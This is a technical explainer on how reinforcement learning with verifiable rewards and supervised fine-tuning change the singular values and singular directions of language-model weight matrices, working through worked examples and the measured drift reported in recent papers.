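# How reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning change the singular values and directions of language-model weights

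## Background: singular values, singular directions and two kinds of fine-tuning

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. It stores nearly everything it has learned in a few hundred large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Developers first set these numbers by pre-training the model on trillions of tokens of text, then adjust them in shorter stages called fine-tuning or post-training. The two main methods in these stages are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). SFT raises the probability of supplied example texts. RLVR has the model write its own answers and rewards the ones that a program confirms as correct.

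Since August 2025, several research groups have compared how RLVR and SFT change a model's weight matrices. They split each matrix into singular values, which measure how strongly it acts, and singular directions, which determine what it responds to and what it produces. Several of them report that RLVR leaves the strongest of these components nearly unchanged, while SFT alters them more. It is much less clear how much of this difference the reward causes, because RLVR also tends to come with smaller weight changes, different data and a later starting point.

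### What a weight matrix does

A transformer, the design behind current language models, represents each token as a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP. A weight matrix $W$ maps a vector $x$ to another vector, $Wx$.

Attention moves information between tokens. Three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key sets how much the other token contributes, and the value is what it contributes. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the operation as

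$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the result back to the width of the token vector. All this happens in several heads side by side, each with its own slice of the matrices. In GPT-3, to take the example in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), the token vector has 12,288 components, and each of the 96 heads in a layer works with queries, keys and values of only 128.

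The MLP then processes each token on its own. Most current models use the SwiGLU form from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), which has three matrices where the original MLP had two. *Prox* (2026), a paper on sparse activations, gives it as

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\big(xW_{\text{up}}\odot\text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)W_{\text{down}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers and damps negative ones. (This formula has $x$ as a row, with the matrix on its right. With $x$ as a column the same map becomes $Wx$, and only the labels "left" and "right" trade places.)

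That makes seven matrices per layer. Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, has 36 layers according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), so it has 252 such matrices, not counting its input and output tables. Its pretrained version is a starting point for some of the comparisons. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the inner workings of these models, describes each block as "reading" from a running vector through one linear projection and "writing" back to it through another. These metaphors are useful because every matrix has input directions it responds to and output directions it produces.

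The fine-tuning discussed here changes the model's weights but not its architecture. If $W_0$ is a weight matrix at the start of a training stage and $W_+$ is the same matrix at the end, the update is $\Delta W = W_+ - W_0$.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In SFT a developer supplies pairs of a prompt $x_i$ and a desired response $y_i$. Training then lowers the loss, which Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, write as

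$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

with $\theta$ standing for all the weights together. Because the model produces text token by token, $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is itself a sum of one logarithm per token. A token with probability 0.01 under the current weights adds 4.6 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1. The pressure therefore falls mostly on tokens that the model would not have produced by itself. The developer fixes the texts in advance. They may come from people or from a stronger model, and nothing guarantees that they resemble the model's own output.

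### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models. Its training objective kept the shape of earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback and put a checking function $v$ where a learned model of human preferences had stood:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

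Here $\pi_\theta$, the policy, is the model that generates the answers. The function $v$ returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other answer. For a mathematics problem, the checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the known answer. For competition programming, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) ran the model's code against test cases. This kind of reward is based on the outcome and isn't assigned to any single step of the reasoning.

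The most common algorithm in the weight studies is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a learned reward model still did the scoring, and *DeepSeek-R1* later paired it with rule-based checks. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, $o_1,\dots,o_G$, and the checker gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each answer then receives an advantage, its reward relative to the group:

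$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages. If all 16 answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same holds if all 16 are wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

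Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantage and lowers that of the others, by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big)\right].$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current weights divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the slightly older copy of the model that wrote the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used refinement of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an example with the usual setting of $\varepsilon=0.2$. If a token in a good answer starts with probability 0.01, the incentive to raise it ends at 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08,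 which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never limits its increase. The first reinforcement stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used a clip ratio of 10, so a token's probability could grow elevenfold before the clip took effect.

The KL penalty limits the model's total distance from an earlier reference model, whereas clipping limits each step relative to a recent one. KL divergence measures how far one distribution of outputs lies from another, and is computed here as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over texts from the current model. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model at the start of the stage. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which further weakened the constraint. *DAPO* dropped the penalty on the grounds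 that a model learning long chains of reasoning may have to move far from where it began, and *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) also states its GRPO objective without a KL term. The KL penalty cannot explain small weight changes in runs that did not use it.

Without the clip and the penalty, GRPO's update resembles SFT's. Both change the weights along $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes a text $y$ more probable. SFT takes $y$ from a dataset and multiplies this gradient by +1, while GRPO samples $y$ from the model and multiplies the gradient by the advantage $A_i$, which may be negative. The source of the texts and the sign of the multiplier could each affect the weight matrices, and a plain comparison of SFT with RLVR can't separate the two effects because both factors change at once.

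Training a model on its own texts is called on-policy training, though in practice training can be more or less on-policy. *DeepSeek-R1* generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch. By the last batch, the model had already been updated 15 times since generating the answers.

### Which weights are the "base"?

RLVR usually follows SFT. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes RLVR as a two-stage pipeline that begins with supervised training on demonstrations, and *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) notes that RLVR typically starts from an SFT checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights after SFT.

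Real pipelines are more complicated. *Tulu 3* put a stage of preference tuning between SFT and RLVR. The larger Qwen3 models went through SFT on long chains of reasoning, then reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, then more SFT, then reinforcement learning on general tasks. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), *DeepSeek-R1* also alternated between the two, and its second round of SFT used about 800,000 samples, most of them drawn from the model that the first round of reinforcement learning had produced. SFT data can therefore come from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a well-known exception to the usual order. It skipped SFT and was trained by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, whose average score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

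The term "base model" is therefore ambiguous, and $W_0$ has to mean the weights at the start of the stage under study, whatever happened to them earlier. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines a pair of updates from Klear-Reasoner-8B, in which SFT started from the pretrained Qwen3-8B-Base and reinforcement learning started from the result of that SFT. The two updates therefore have different matrices $W_0$. Several other reward-trained models in the same collection started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been through SFT. If the SFT update is larger in a pair where SFT went first, one reason may be that it had more to change. A pair in which both updates start from the same pretrained weights, such as the one from Qwen3-14B-Base, doesn't have this problem.

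### Splitting a matrix into directions and strengths

Every real matrix $W$ has a singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$W=U\Sigma V^\top=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of inputs, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of outputs. To compute $Wx$, one multiplies the component of $x$ along each $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$, puts the result along $u_i$, and adds up the resulting vectors. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, and the spectrum is the list of them from largest to smallest. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries of $W$, and its square root is the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the usual measure of a matrix's size.

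The $k$ terms with the largest singular values form the best rank-$k$ approximation to $W$. Their output directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$ span a principal subspace, and so do their input directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$. The researcher chooses $k$. Principal directions are the ones $W$ amplifies most, which are not necessarily the most important. A weakly amplified direction can matter a lot if typical inputs lie along it or if later layers magnify the result.

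How far has a principal subspace turned during training? Comparing the old $u_1$ with the new $u_1$, the old $u_2$ with the new $u_2$ and so on is treacherous, because two directions with nearly equal singular values can trade places after a tiny change. Principal angles avoid the trouble by comparing the subspaces whole. Put the first $k$ output directions of $W_0$ into the columns of a matrix $U_{0,k}$ and those of $W_+$ into $U_{+,k}$. The product $U_{0,k}^\top U_{+,k}$ is a $k\times k$ table of dot products. Its singular values lie between 0 and 1, and they are the cosines of the principal angles:

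$$\cos\theta_i=\sigma_i\big(U_{0,k}^\top U_{+,k}\big),\qquad i=1,\dots,k.$$

The same recipe with $V$ gives the angles for the input side. If every angle is 0°, the subspace has not changed. An angle of 90° means that some direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other. For scale, two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically meet at about 89°, so even an angle of 30° is much smaller than chance would give. The measure is uninformative when $k$ equals the full dimension of the space, because both subspaces are then the whole space and every angle is 0° no matter what training did.

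### A 2-by-2 example

Let the base matrix be

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are 3 and 1, and its singular directions are the coordinate axes. Now consider two updates:

$$\Delta W_A=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1\\0.1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

They are equally large by any usual standard. Both have Frobenius norm 0.141, and both have singular values 0.1 and 0.1 of their own. (The singular values of $\Delta W$ are one thing and the change in the singular values of $W$ is another, and the two are easy to confuse.)

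Update A gives a matrix with singular values 3.1 and 1.1. Each has grown by 0.1, and the axes have not moved. For update B, the new matrix is symmetric and its singular values are

$$2\pm\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}\approx 3.005\ \text{and}\ 0.995.$$

Each singular value has changed by only 0.005, a twentieth as much. But the singular directions have turned by about 2.9°, the angle $\theta$ that satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2(0.1)/(3-1)=0.1$.

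How far the singular directions rotate depends on the gap between the singular values as well as on the update. If the 1 in $W_0$ were 2.9, the gap would shrink from 2 to 0.1, and update B would rotate the directions by almost 32°. A large rotation is therefore weak evidence of a large update when the singular values are close together.

### Three questions that need separate answers

"The spectrum is stable", "the directions are preserved" and "the update avoids the principal weights" are three different claims, though papers on this subject often treat them as one finding. The example above already shows that the first two differ. The principal weights in the third claim are the individual entries that are largest in a low-rank approximation of $W_0$. For the matrix above, the rank-one approximation keeps the 3 and drops the 1, so the top-left entry is the only principal weight. The table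 adds two more updates with the same Frobenius norm.

| Update to $W_0$ | New singular values | Rotation | Principal weight changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on both diagonal entries | 3.100, 1.100 | 0° | yes |
| 0.1 on both off-diagonal entries | 3.005, 0.995 | 2.9° | no |
| 0.141 on the top-left entry only | 3.141, 1.000 | 0° | yes |
| 0.141 on the bottom-right entry only | 3.000, 1.141 | 0° | no |

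To a first approximation, an update $\Delta W$ changes the singular value $\sigma_i$ of $W_0$ by $u_i^\top\Delta W\,v_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the corresponding left and right singular vectors. This is a diagonal entry of $\Delta W$ written in the singular directions of $W_0$. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, only a thousand of the million entries are on the diagonal, so an update in a random direction would put about a thousandth of its squared size there. A small random update would therefore also leave the largest singular values nearly unchanged. We can learn little about a training method from stable singular values unless we compare them with an isotropic reference, which is the result for a random update of equal size.

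Whether the singular directions rotate depends on the off-diagonal entries of the update, written in the singular directions of $W_0$, and on the gaps between singular values. Smaller gaps usually mean more rotation. A matrix can keep almost the same singular values and still respond most strongly to different inputs.

**Where in the matrix the update lies.** The update in the second row of the table leaves the principal weight untouched, yet it is the only one of the four that rotates the principal direction. An update can therefore be off-principal in its entries without being off-principal in its subspaces. A matrix's entries, unlike its singular values, also depend on the coordinate system. Rotating the axes by 45° turns $W_0$ into a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its rank-one approximation has 1.5 in all four places, so no entry is more principal than another. Real weight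 matrices do have preferred coordinates, if only because the optimizer and the number format treat each entry separately. It therefore makes sense to ask which entries an update changes, but that question needs separate evidence from the question about subspaces.

In November 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that RLVR barely changes the leading singular values, barely rotates the principal subspaces and avoids the principal weights, whereas SFT distorts the spectrum and targets those weights. They attributed this difference to a distinct optimization regime, in which the pretrained model's geometry steers RLVR away from the principal directions.

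## How much the singular values change

Of these three claims, the one about singular values is the easiest to put a number on. List the singular values of $W_0$ from largest to smallest, do the same for $W_+$, and subtract one list from the other. Nobody has to decide which old direction corresponds to which new one. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues divided the length of this difference by the length of the original list:

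$$\text{NSS}(W)=\frac{\|\sigma(W_+)-\sigma(W_0)\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|_2}.$$

This is the normalized spectral drift. In July 2026 a second paper with the same first author took the measurement further. Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, used two ratios:

$$\delta_\Sigma=\frac{\|\sigma(W_+)-\sigma(W_0)\|_2}{\|W_0\|_F},\qquad \rho_\Sigma=\frac{\|\sigma(W_+)-\sigma(W_0)\|_2}{\|\Delta W\|_F}.$$

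The ratio $\delta_\Sigma$ is the same as the earlier measure, because the Euclidean norm of a matrix's singular values equals its Frobenius norm. $\delta_\Sigma$ gives the drift relative to the base weights, and $\rho_\Sigma$ gives it relative to the update.

In the 2-by-2 example, the drift relative to the base is very different from the drift relative to the update. The base matrix had singular values 3 and 1, so its norm is 3.16. Adding 0.1 to both diagonal entries gives a drift of 4.5% of the base and 100% of the update. Adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries gives a drift of 0.22% of the base and 5% of the update. If the diagonal update is a thousand times smaller, the drift is still 100% of the update but only 0.0045% of the base, which looks like near-perfect preservation. A tiny $\delta_\Sigma$ may therefore mean only that the update was tiny.

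### Drift as a distance

We can divide the drift in singular values by the size of the change in weights because both are distances between matrices. The drift, $\|\sigma(W_+)-\sigma(W_0)\|_2$, is the distance from $W_+$ to the nearest matrix with the same singular values as $W_0$, whatever its singular directions.

The proof in *ISO* is short. Let $Z$ be any matrix with the base spectrum. The squared distance from $W_+$ to $Z$ is the sum of their squared norms minus twice the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Every such $Z$ has the same norm as $W_0$, so only the sum of products depends on which $Z$ one picks. A classical result, von Neumann's trace inequality, says that it can't exceed $\sum_k\sigma_k(W_+)\sigma_k(W_0)$. The matrix $U_+\Sigma_0V_+^\top$, which combines the trained directions with the base singular values, reaches that maximum. Substituting it gives

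$$\min_Z\|W_+-Z\|_F^2=\sum_k\big(\sigma_k(W_+)-\sigma_k(W_0)\big)^2.$$

(If some singular values repeat, there may be several nearest matrices, but they are all equally near.)

$W_0$ has the base spectrum and lies at distance $\|\Delta W\|_F$ from $W_+$, so the nearest matrix with that spectrum is at most that far away. Therefore $\rho_\Sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.03 means that the nearest matrix with the base singular values is 3% as far from $W_+$ as $W_0$ is.

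### The measured drift

*The Path Not Taken* compares singular values layer by layer in three sets of models. The 8B set is the Klear-Reasoner sequence of SFT followed by RLVR. The 1.5B set includes a very long RLVR run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The 14B set has two models that other researchers trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and one with RLVR. In all three sets, RLVR leaves the singular values nearly identical to those of the base weights, while SFT changes them markedly. The 14B set is the most informative because its two models started from the same weights and ended up about equally good at mathematics, so neither starting point nor mathematical skill can explain the difference.

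Zhu and colleagues then ran the same check on models trained outside mathematics and code. Six were agents trained from Qwen3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, for tasks such as web research, software engineering and simulated shopping. Two were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other developers had tuned to human preferences with DPO and SimPO. The singular values again stayed close to those of the base model in every case.

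The DPO and SimPO results fit the theory less well than they may seem to. Both methods learn from a fixed set of answer pairs, one preferred and one rejected, without generating new answers during training or checking answers with a program. If the spectrum still stays stable, neither verifiable rewards nor fresh samples from the model can be necessary for that stability. Zhu and colleagues take the results as a sign that all such training shares one optimization bias, but it's also possible that all these models simply received small updates.

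*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) applies the same normalized drift to matrices of activations, the vectors that a model computes while it processes text, and finds considerably smaller shifts after RL than after SFT. Because this result concerns activations, it doesn't establish how the weights changed. It also has the same weakness as $\delta_\Sigma$, since a smaller weight update would normally change the activations less.

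The most detailed figures come from the long 1.5B run. SFT turned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and more than 3,000 RLVR updates then turned that model into Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. For the RLVR stage, *ISO* reports a drift of about 0.01% of the base norm. Relative to the update, the drift averages about 2% per matrix. Pooling all the matrices before taking the ratio gives 3%, with more weight on matrices that have large updates. In the SFT stage, many singular values shrank, and the drift averaged about 32% of the update. Relative to the base, the drift was 100 to 1,000 times larger than in the RLVR stage.

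Dividing $\delta_\Sigma$ by $\rho_\Sigma$ gives a rough estimate of the total weight change relative to the base weights, $\|\Delta W\|_F/\|W_0\|_F$. For RLVR this is 0.01% divided by 3%, or about 0.3% after thousands of updates. For SFT it is between 3% and 30%. Most of the gap in $\delta_\Sigma$ between the two stages therefore comes from the size of the weight change, and only about a factor of ten comes from the fraction of it that went into the singular values.

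Comparing the weights only before and after RLVR can't rule out that the singular values changed during training and then changed back. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-4B-Base themselves and measured the drift every 10 updates up to update 190. The average drift stayed below 0.002% of the base norm throughout, and was about 1.6% of the update. In another experiment, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they made the singular values separate trainable parameters so that the optimizer could adjust them directly. Those singular values drifted by only 0.0065%.

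### What a random update would do

A drift of 2% or 3% of the update is strong evidence that RLVR protects the spectrum only if an update without this tendency would cause much more drift.

To first order, an update $\Delta W$ changes the singular value $\sigma_k$ by $u_k^\top\Delta W\,v_k$. This follows from writing $\sigma_k=u_k^\top Wv_k$ and changing all three factors slightly. The singular vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ keep unit length, so a small change to either must be at right angles to it. Because $Wv_k$ points along $u_k$ and $W^\top u_k$ points along $v_k$, these changes contribute nothing, and only the change in $W$ is left.

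For a matrix with $d_\text{out}$ rows and $d_\text{in}$ columns, only the $q=\min(d_\text{out},d_\text{in})$ diagonal coordinates of the update matter to first order. The average share of its squared size that a random update puts there is

$$\frac{q}{d_\text{out}d_\text{in}}=\frac{1}{\max(d_\text{out},d_\text{in})}.$$

The query and attention output matrices in the 1.5B model are 1,536 by 1,536, so the share is 1/1,536. The ratio $\rho_\Sigma$ uses lengths rather than squared lengths, so its expected value is $\sqrt{1/1536}$, or about 2.6%.

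That is very close to what RLVR produced. The match improves when one takes the other matrices into account. The MLP matrices of the same model measure 1,536 by 8,960, for which the random value is 1.1%. The key and value matrices are smaller, but their longer side is also 1,536, so they again give 2.6%. Averaging over the seven matrices in a layer gives 1.9%, and the reported average for RLVR is about 2%. For Qwen3-4B-Base the same arithmetic gives 1.4%, against a reported 1.6%. (The pooled figure of 3% for the 1.5B model is somewhat higher than a random update would give.)

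To compare matrices of different shapes, *ISO* divides the observed share by the random one:

$$\kappa_\text{spec}=\frac{d_\text{out}d_\text{in}}{q}\cdot\frac{\|\text{diag}(U_0^\top\Delta W\,V_0)\|_2^2}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}.$$

This normalized energy averages 1 for a random direction. It would be well below 1 for updates steered away from the singular values and well above 1 for updates concentrated on them. The averages for each type of matrix range from 1.02 to 1.35 in the long 1.5B run, and from 89 to 1,364 in the SFT stage before it.

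On this measure, RLVR looks like a random direction and the SFT run is the unusual one. RLVR left the singular values almost unchanged, but so would nearly any update of the same size. There is no sign that anything protects them, although the earlier result seemed to suggest it. If anything, RLVR changes them slightly more than a random update would. Its $\kappa_\text{spec}$ of 1.35 is a small but real departure from randomness, since random variation for a single 1,536-by-1,536 matrix is only about 4%.

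*The Path Not Taken* had argued that the geometry of a pretrained model steers RLVR into directions that preserve the spectrum. Part of its case was a theorem that limits the drift by the size of the update:

$$\sum_i\big(\sigma_i(W_+)-\sigma_i(W_0)\big)^2\le\|\Delta W\|_F^2.$$

The theorem is correct, but it applies to any update, including SFT updates and random ones. It shows that small updates change the singular values only slightly, and gives no reason to think that RLVR's updates change them less than other updates of the same size. In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues accept this point. They distinguish the observation that the singular values change little from the claim that the optimizer is biased toward keeping them close to their original values, and their evidence supports only the observation.

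A normalized energy near 1 doesn't rule out the possibility that RLVR avoids changing the very largest singular values. The measure sums the changes to all the singular values, and the largest few contribute very little to the total. If RLVR avoided changing the top 10 of 1,536 singular values and treated the rest at random, the normalized energy would be about 0.99, which is too close to 1 to distinguish. Testing this would require computing the same ratio for the top $k$ coordinates alone. The stable curves in *The Path Not Taken* don't provide this test, because they aren't compared with a random update.

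The measure covers 1,536 of the update's more than two million coordinates. An update could be highly organized and still have an ordinary share of its size in those coordinates, so a value near 1 does not mean that the update is random in any other respect.

### Two 14-billion-parameter models from one base

The two stages of the 1.5B model had different starting points, so the SFT stage may have been unusual because of where it began. An appendix to *ISO* avoids this problem by comparing two public models that both descend from Qwen2.5-14B, one trained with RLVR and the other with SFT on distilled data (text written by a stronger model). Zhu and colleagues measured both against the shared base, using only the seven matrices per layer that all the models share.

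The drift is still much smaller for RLVR than for SFT. Relative to the base norm, it is about 0.0006% for RLVR. For SFT, it is about 1% in most types of matrix and about 40% in the attention output matrices. The normalized energy averages 1.9 for RLVR and 873 for SFT. The table lists these figures alongside the earlier ones.

| Training stage | Drift relative to base | Drift relative to update | Normalized energy (random = 1) |
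|---|---|---|---|
| SFT from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | roughly 1% to 10% | 32% | 89 to 1,364 |
| RLVR from the result of that SFT | about 0.01% | 2% (pooled: 3%) | 1.02 to 1.35 |
| RLVR from Qwen3-4B-Base, 190 updates | below 0.002% | 1.6% | of order 1 |
| SFT from Qwen2.5-14B | about 1%; attention output 40% | — | 117 to 4,810 |
| RLVR from Qwen2.5-14B | about 0.0006% | — | 1.4 to 3.2 |

A different starting point therefore can't explain why SFT puts so much of its update into the singular values. The size of the update can't explain it directly either, since the normalized energy divides by that size. But the two models still differ in data, objective, optimizer settings and amount of training. This is the fairest comparison with a calibrated measurement, but it covers only one pair of models. The two models from Qwen3-14B-Base are better matched in one way, because they reached similar accuracy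 in mathematics, but the evidence for them is the uncalibrated drift.

The RLVR values range from 1.4 to 3.2, which is further above 1 than in the 1.5B run, and the largest deviations are in the earliest layers. This RLVR run put two or three times as much of its update into some spectrum-changing coordinates as chance would. That excess is negligible compared with SFT, but it means the run favored those coordinates rather than avoiding them.

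The highest SFT value in the table, 4,810 for the attention output matrices of Qwen2.5-14B, is surprisingly close to the maximum possible. The normalized energy reaches its maximum, the length of the matrix's longer side, when the whole update lies in the spectrum-changing coordinates. These matrices are 5,120 by 5,120, so 4,810 is 94% of the maximum. This means about 94% of the squared size of the SFT update went into strengthening or weakening existing singular directions, and very little went into turning them.

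Multiplying a matrix by a constant would produce this pattern, because it changes every singular value by the same percentage and rotates nothing. It would score exactly 5,120. For a drift of 40%, the constant would have to be around 0.6 or 1.4. Weight decay is one common source of such rescaling. It is a setting in the widely used optimizer AdamW that shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, it would shrink the weights by about 1% over 10,000 steps. Most of the other matrices drifted by about that much, and the 1.5B model's singular values did shrink during SFT. But the match may be a coincidence, and weight decay at such settings could not produce a change of 40%.

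If much of the drift is uniform rescaling, "SFT distorts the spectrum" would mean something different, because the drift may come from an optimizer setting and have little to do with learning from example texts. A simple check is to remove from $\Delta W$ the part that is a multiple of $W_0$ and compute the normalized energy of what remains. Until someone does this for the SFT models, the large values show that the updates line up with the base matrix's singular directions, but not that SFT has changed the relative strengths of those directions.

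### Supervised training that leaves the spectrum alone

In August 2025, three months before *The Path Not Taken*, Jin and colleagues reported more direct evidence that SFT need not change the singular values much. They trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, on a card game in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. They plotted the singular values of the query, key and value matrices before and after each stage, and the curves were nearly indistinguishable in every case. Individual singular values changed by 0 to 0.005, and the pattern was broadly similar for SFT and reinforcement learning.

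The singular values barely changed, even though SFT and reinforcement learning both changed the model's behavior considerably. Accuracy on the game itself rose throughout SFT. On a variant in which the jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10, the Llama model's accuracy reached 17.5% early in SFT and fell to 9.0% by the end, then reinforcement learning raised it back to 15.4%.

Jin, Luan and colleagues extended the work in September 2025 in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* and found the same stability. When they put earlier singular values back into the trained matrices, performance barely changed. Their SFT comparison for Llama runs from checkpoint 140, where accuracy on the variant peaked, to checkpoint 1,100, so it leaves out any changes before checkpoint 140.

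A change of 0.005 in a singular value is an absolute figure, while Zhu and colleagues measured drift relative to the base weights. If all 4,096 singular values of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix changed by 0.005, the total drift would be 0.32. With typical entries of 0.02, such a matrix has a norm of about 82, so the drift would be at most 0.4% of the base. That is less than the 1% or more in Zhu and colleagues' SFT models, but it could be forty times the 0.01% in their long RLVR run. The absolute range is therefore too coarse to show whether reinforcement learning changed the singular values less than SFT did.

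The training was also different. The distilled models learned from long reasoning texts on many subjects, whereas Jin, Luan and colleagues ran SFT on a single narrow task with a learning rate of 0.000001, the same value that Zhu and colleagues used for their RLVR runs in *The Path Not Taken*. Such a run may make only a small update, which can't cause much drift. The card-game experiments therefore show that SFT doesn't always distort the spectrum. They don't refute the narrower claim that SFT puts a larger share of its update into the singular values, because neither paper divides the change by the size of the update. An SFT run could leave the spectrum nearly intact and still have a normalized energy of 100.

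In their August paper, Jin and colleagues offer a reason why fine-tuning should leave singular values unchanged. Suppose a model applies $W_1$ and then $W_2$. Rotating the output of $W_1$ and building the reverse rotation into $W_2$ changes the singular directions of both matrices, but not their singular values or the product $W_2W_1$. Jin and colleagues argue that the optimizer gradually makes such rotations because they require a smaller squared change in the weights than changing the singular values does.

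This argument doesn't work, because a weight change of size $\eta$ has squared size $\eta^2$ whether it rotates directions or alters singular values. Also, a rotation that leaves the output unchanged leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction and plain gradient descent would not move in it. There are far more ways to change a large matrix's directions than its singular values, which explains the observation without any bias in the optimizer.

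Other work suggests that fine-tuning commonly changes singular values only slightly. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) compares vision models before and after fine-tuning and finds relative spectral distances generally below 0.03. The exceptions are ConvNeXt models pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images with text. Their singular values changed substantially more, so the amount of change can depend on the type of pretraining as well as the type of fine-tuning.

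*GRRR* (2026), a study of post-training in language models, goes further and reports that singular values stay almost unchanged even when the update is large. That seems to contradict the 14B result, but its measures respond to different things. One is the cosine between the two lists of singular values,

$$\frac{\sigma(W_0)\cdot\sigma(W_+)}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|_2\,\|\sigma(W_+)\|_2},$$

which equals 1 when the lists are proportional. The other takes each change in a singular value, divides it by the largest singular value of the base matrix, and keeps the biggest result. A few very large singular values dominate the cosine, so it says little about the rest of the spectrum. In the 2-by-2 example, the update that added 0.1 to both diagonal entries went entirely into the singular values, yet the cosine is 0.9998.

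The cosine also does not detect uniform rescaling. If SFT multiplied every attention output matrix in the 14B model by 0.6, the drift relative to the base would be 40%, but the cosine would still be exactly 1.

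## How far the principal directions rotate

Stable singular values do not indicate how far training rotates the corresponding singular directions. Rotation is harder to measure than drift in the singular values, because the tenth direction of the trained matrix may not correspond to the tenth direction of the base matrix.

### Why single directions mislead

Replacing both $u_k$ and $v_k$ with their negatives leaves $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ unchanged, so software may return either pair. A direction that never moved can therefore appear to have turned by 180°. In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues correct for this by negating both trained vectors whenever the dot product of the original and trained $u_k$ is negative.

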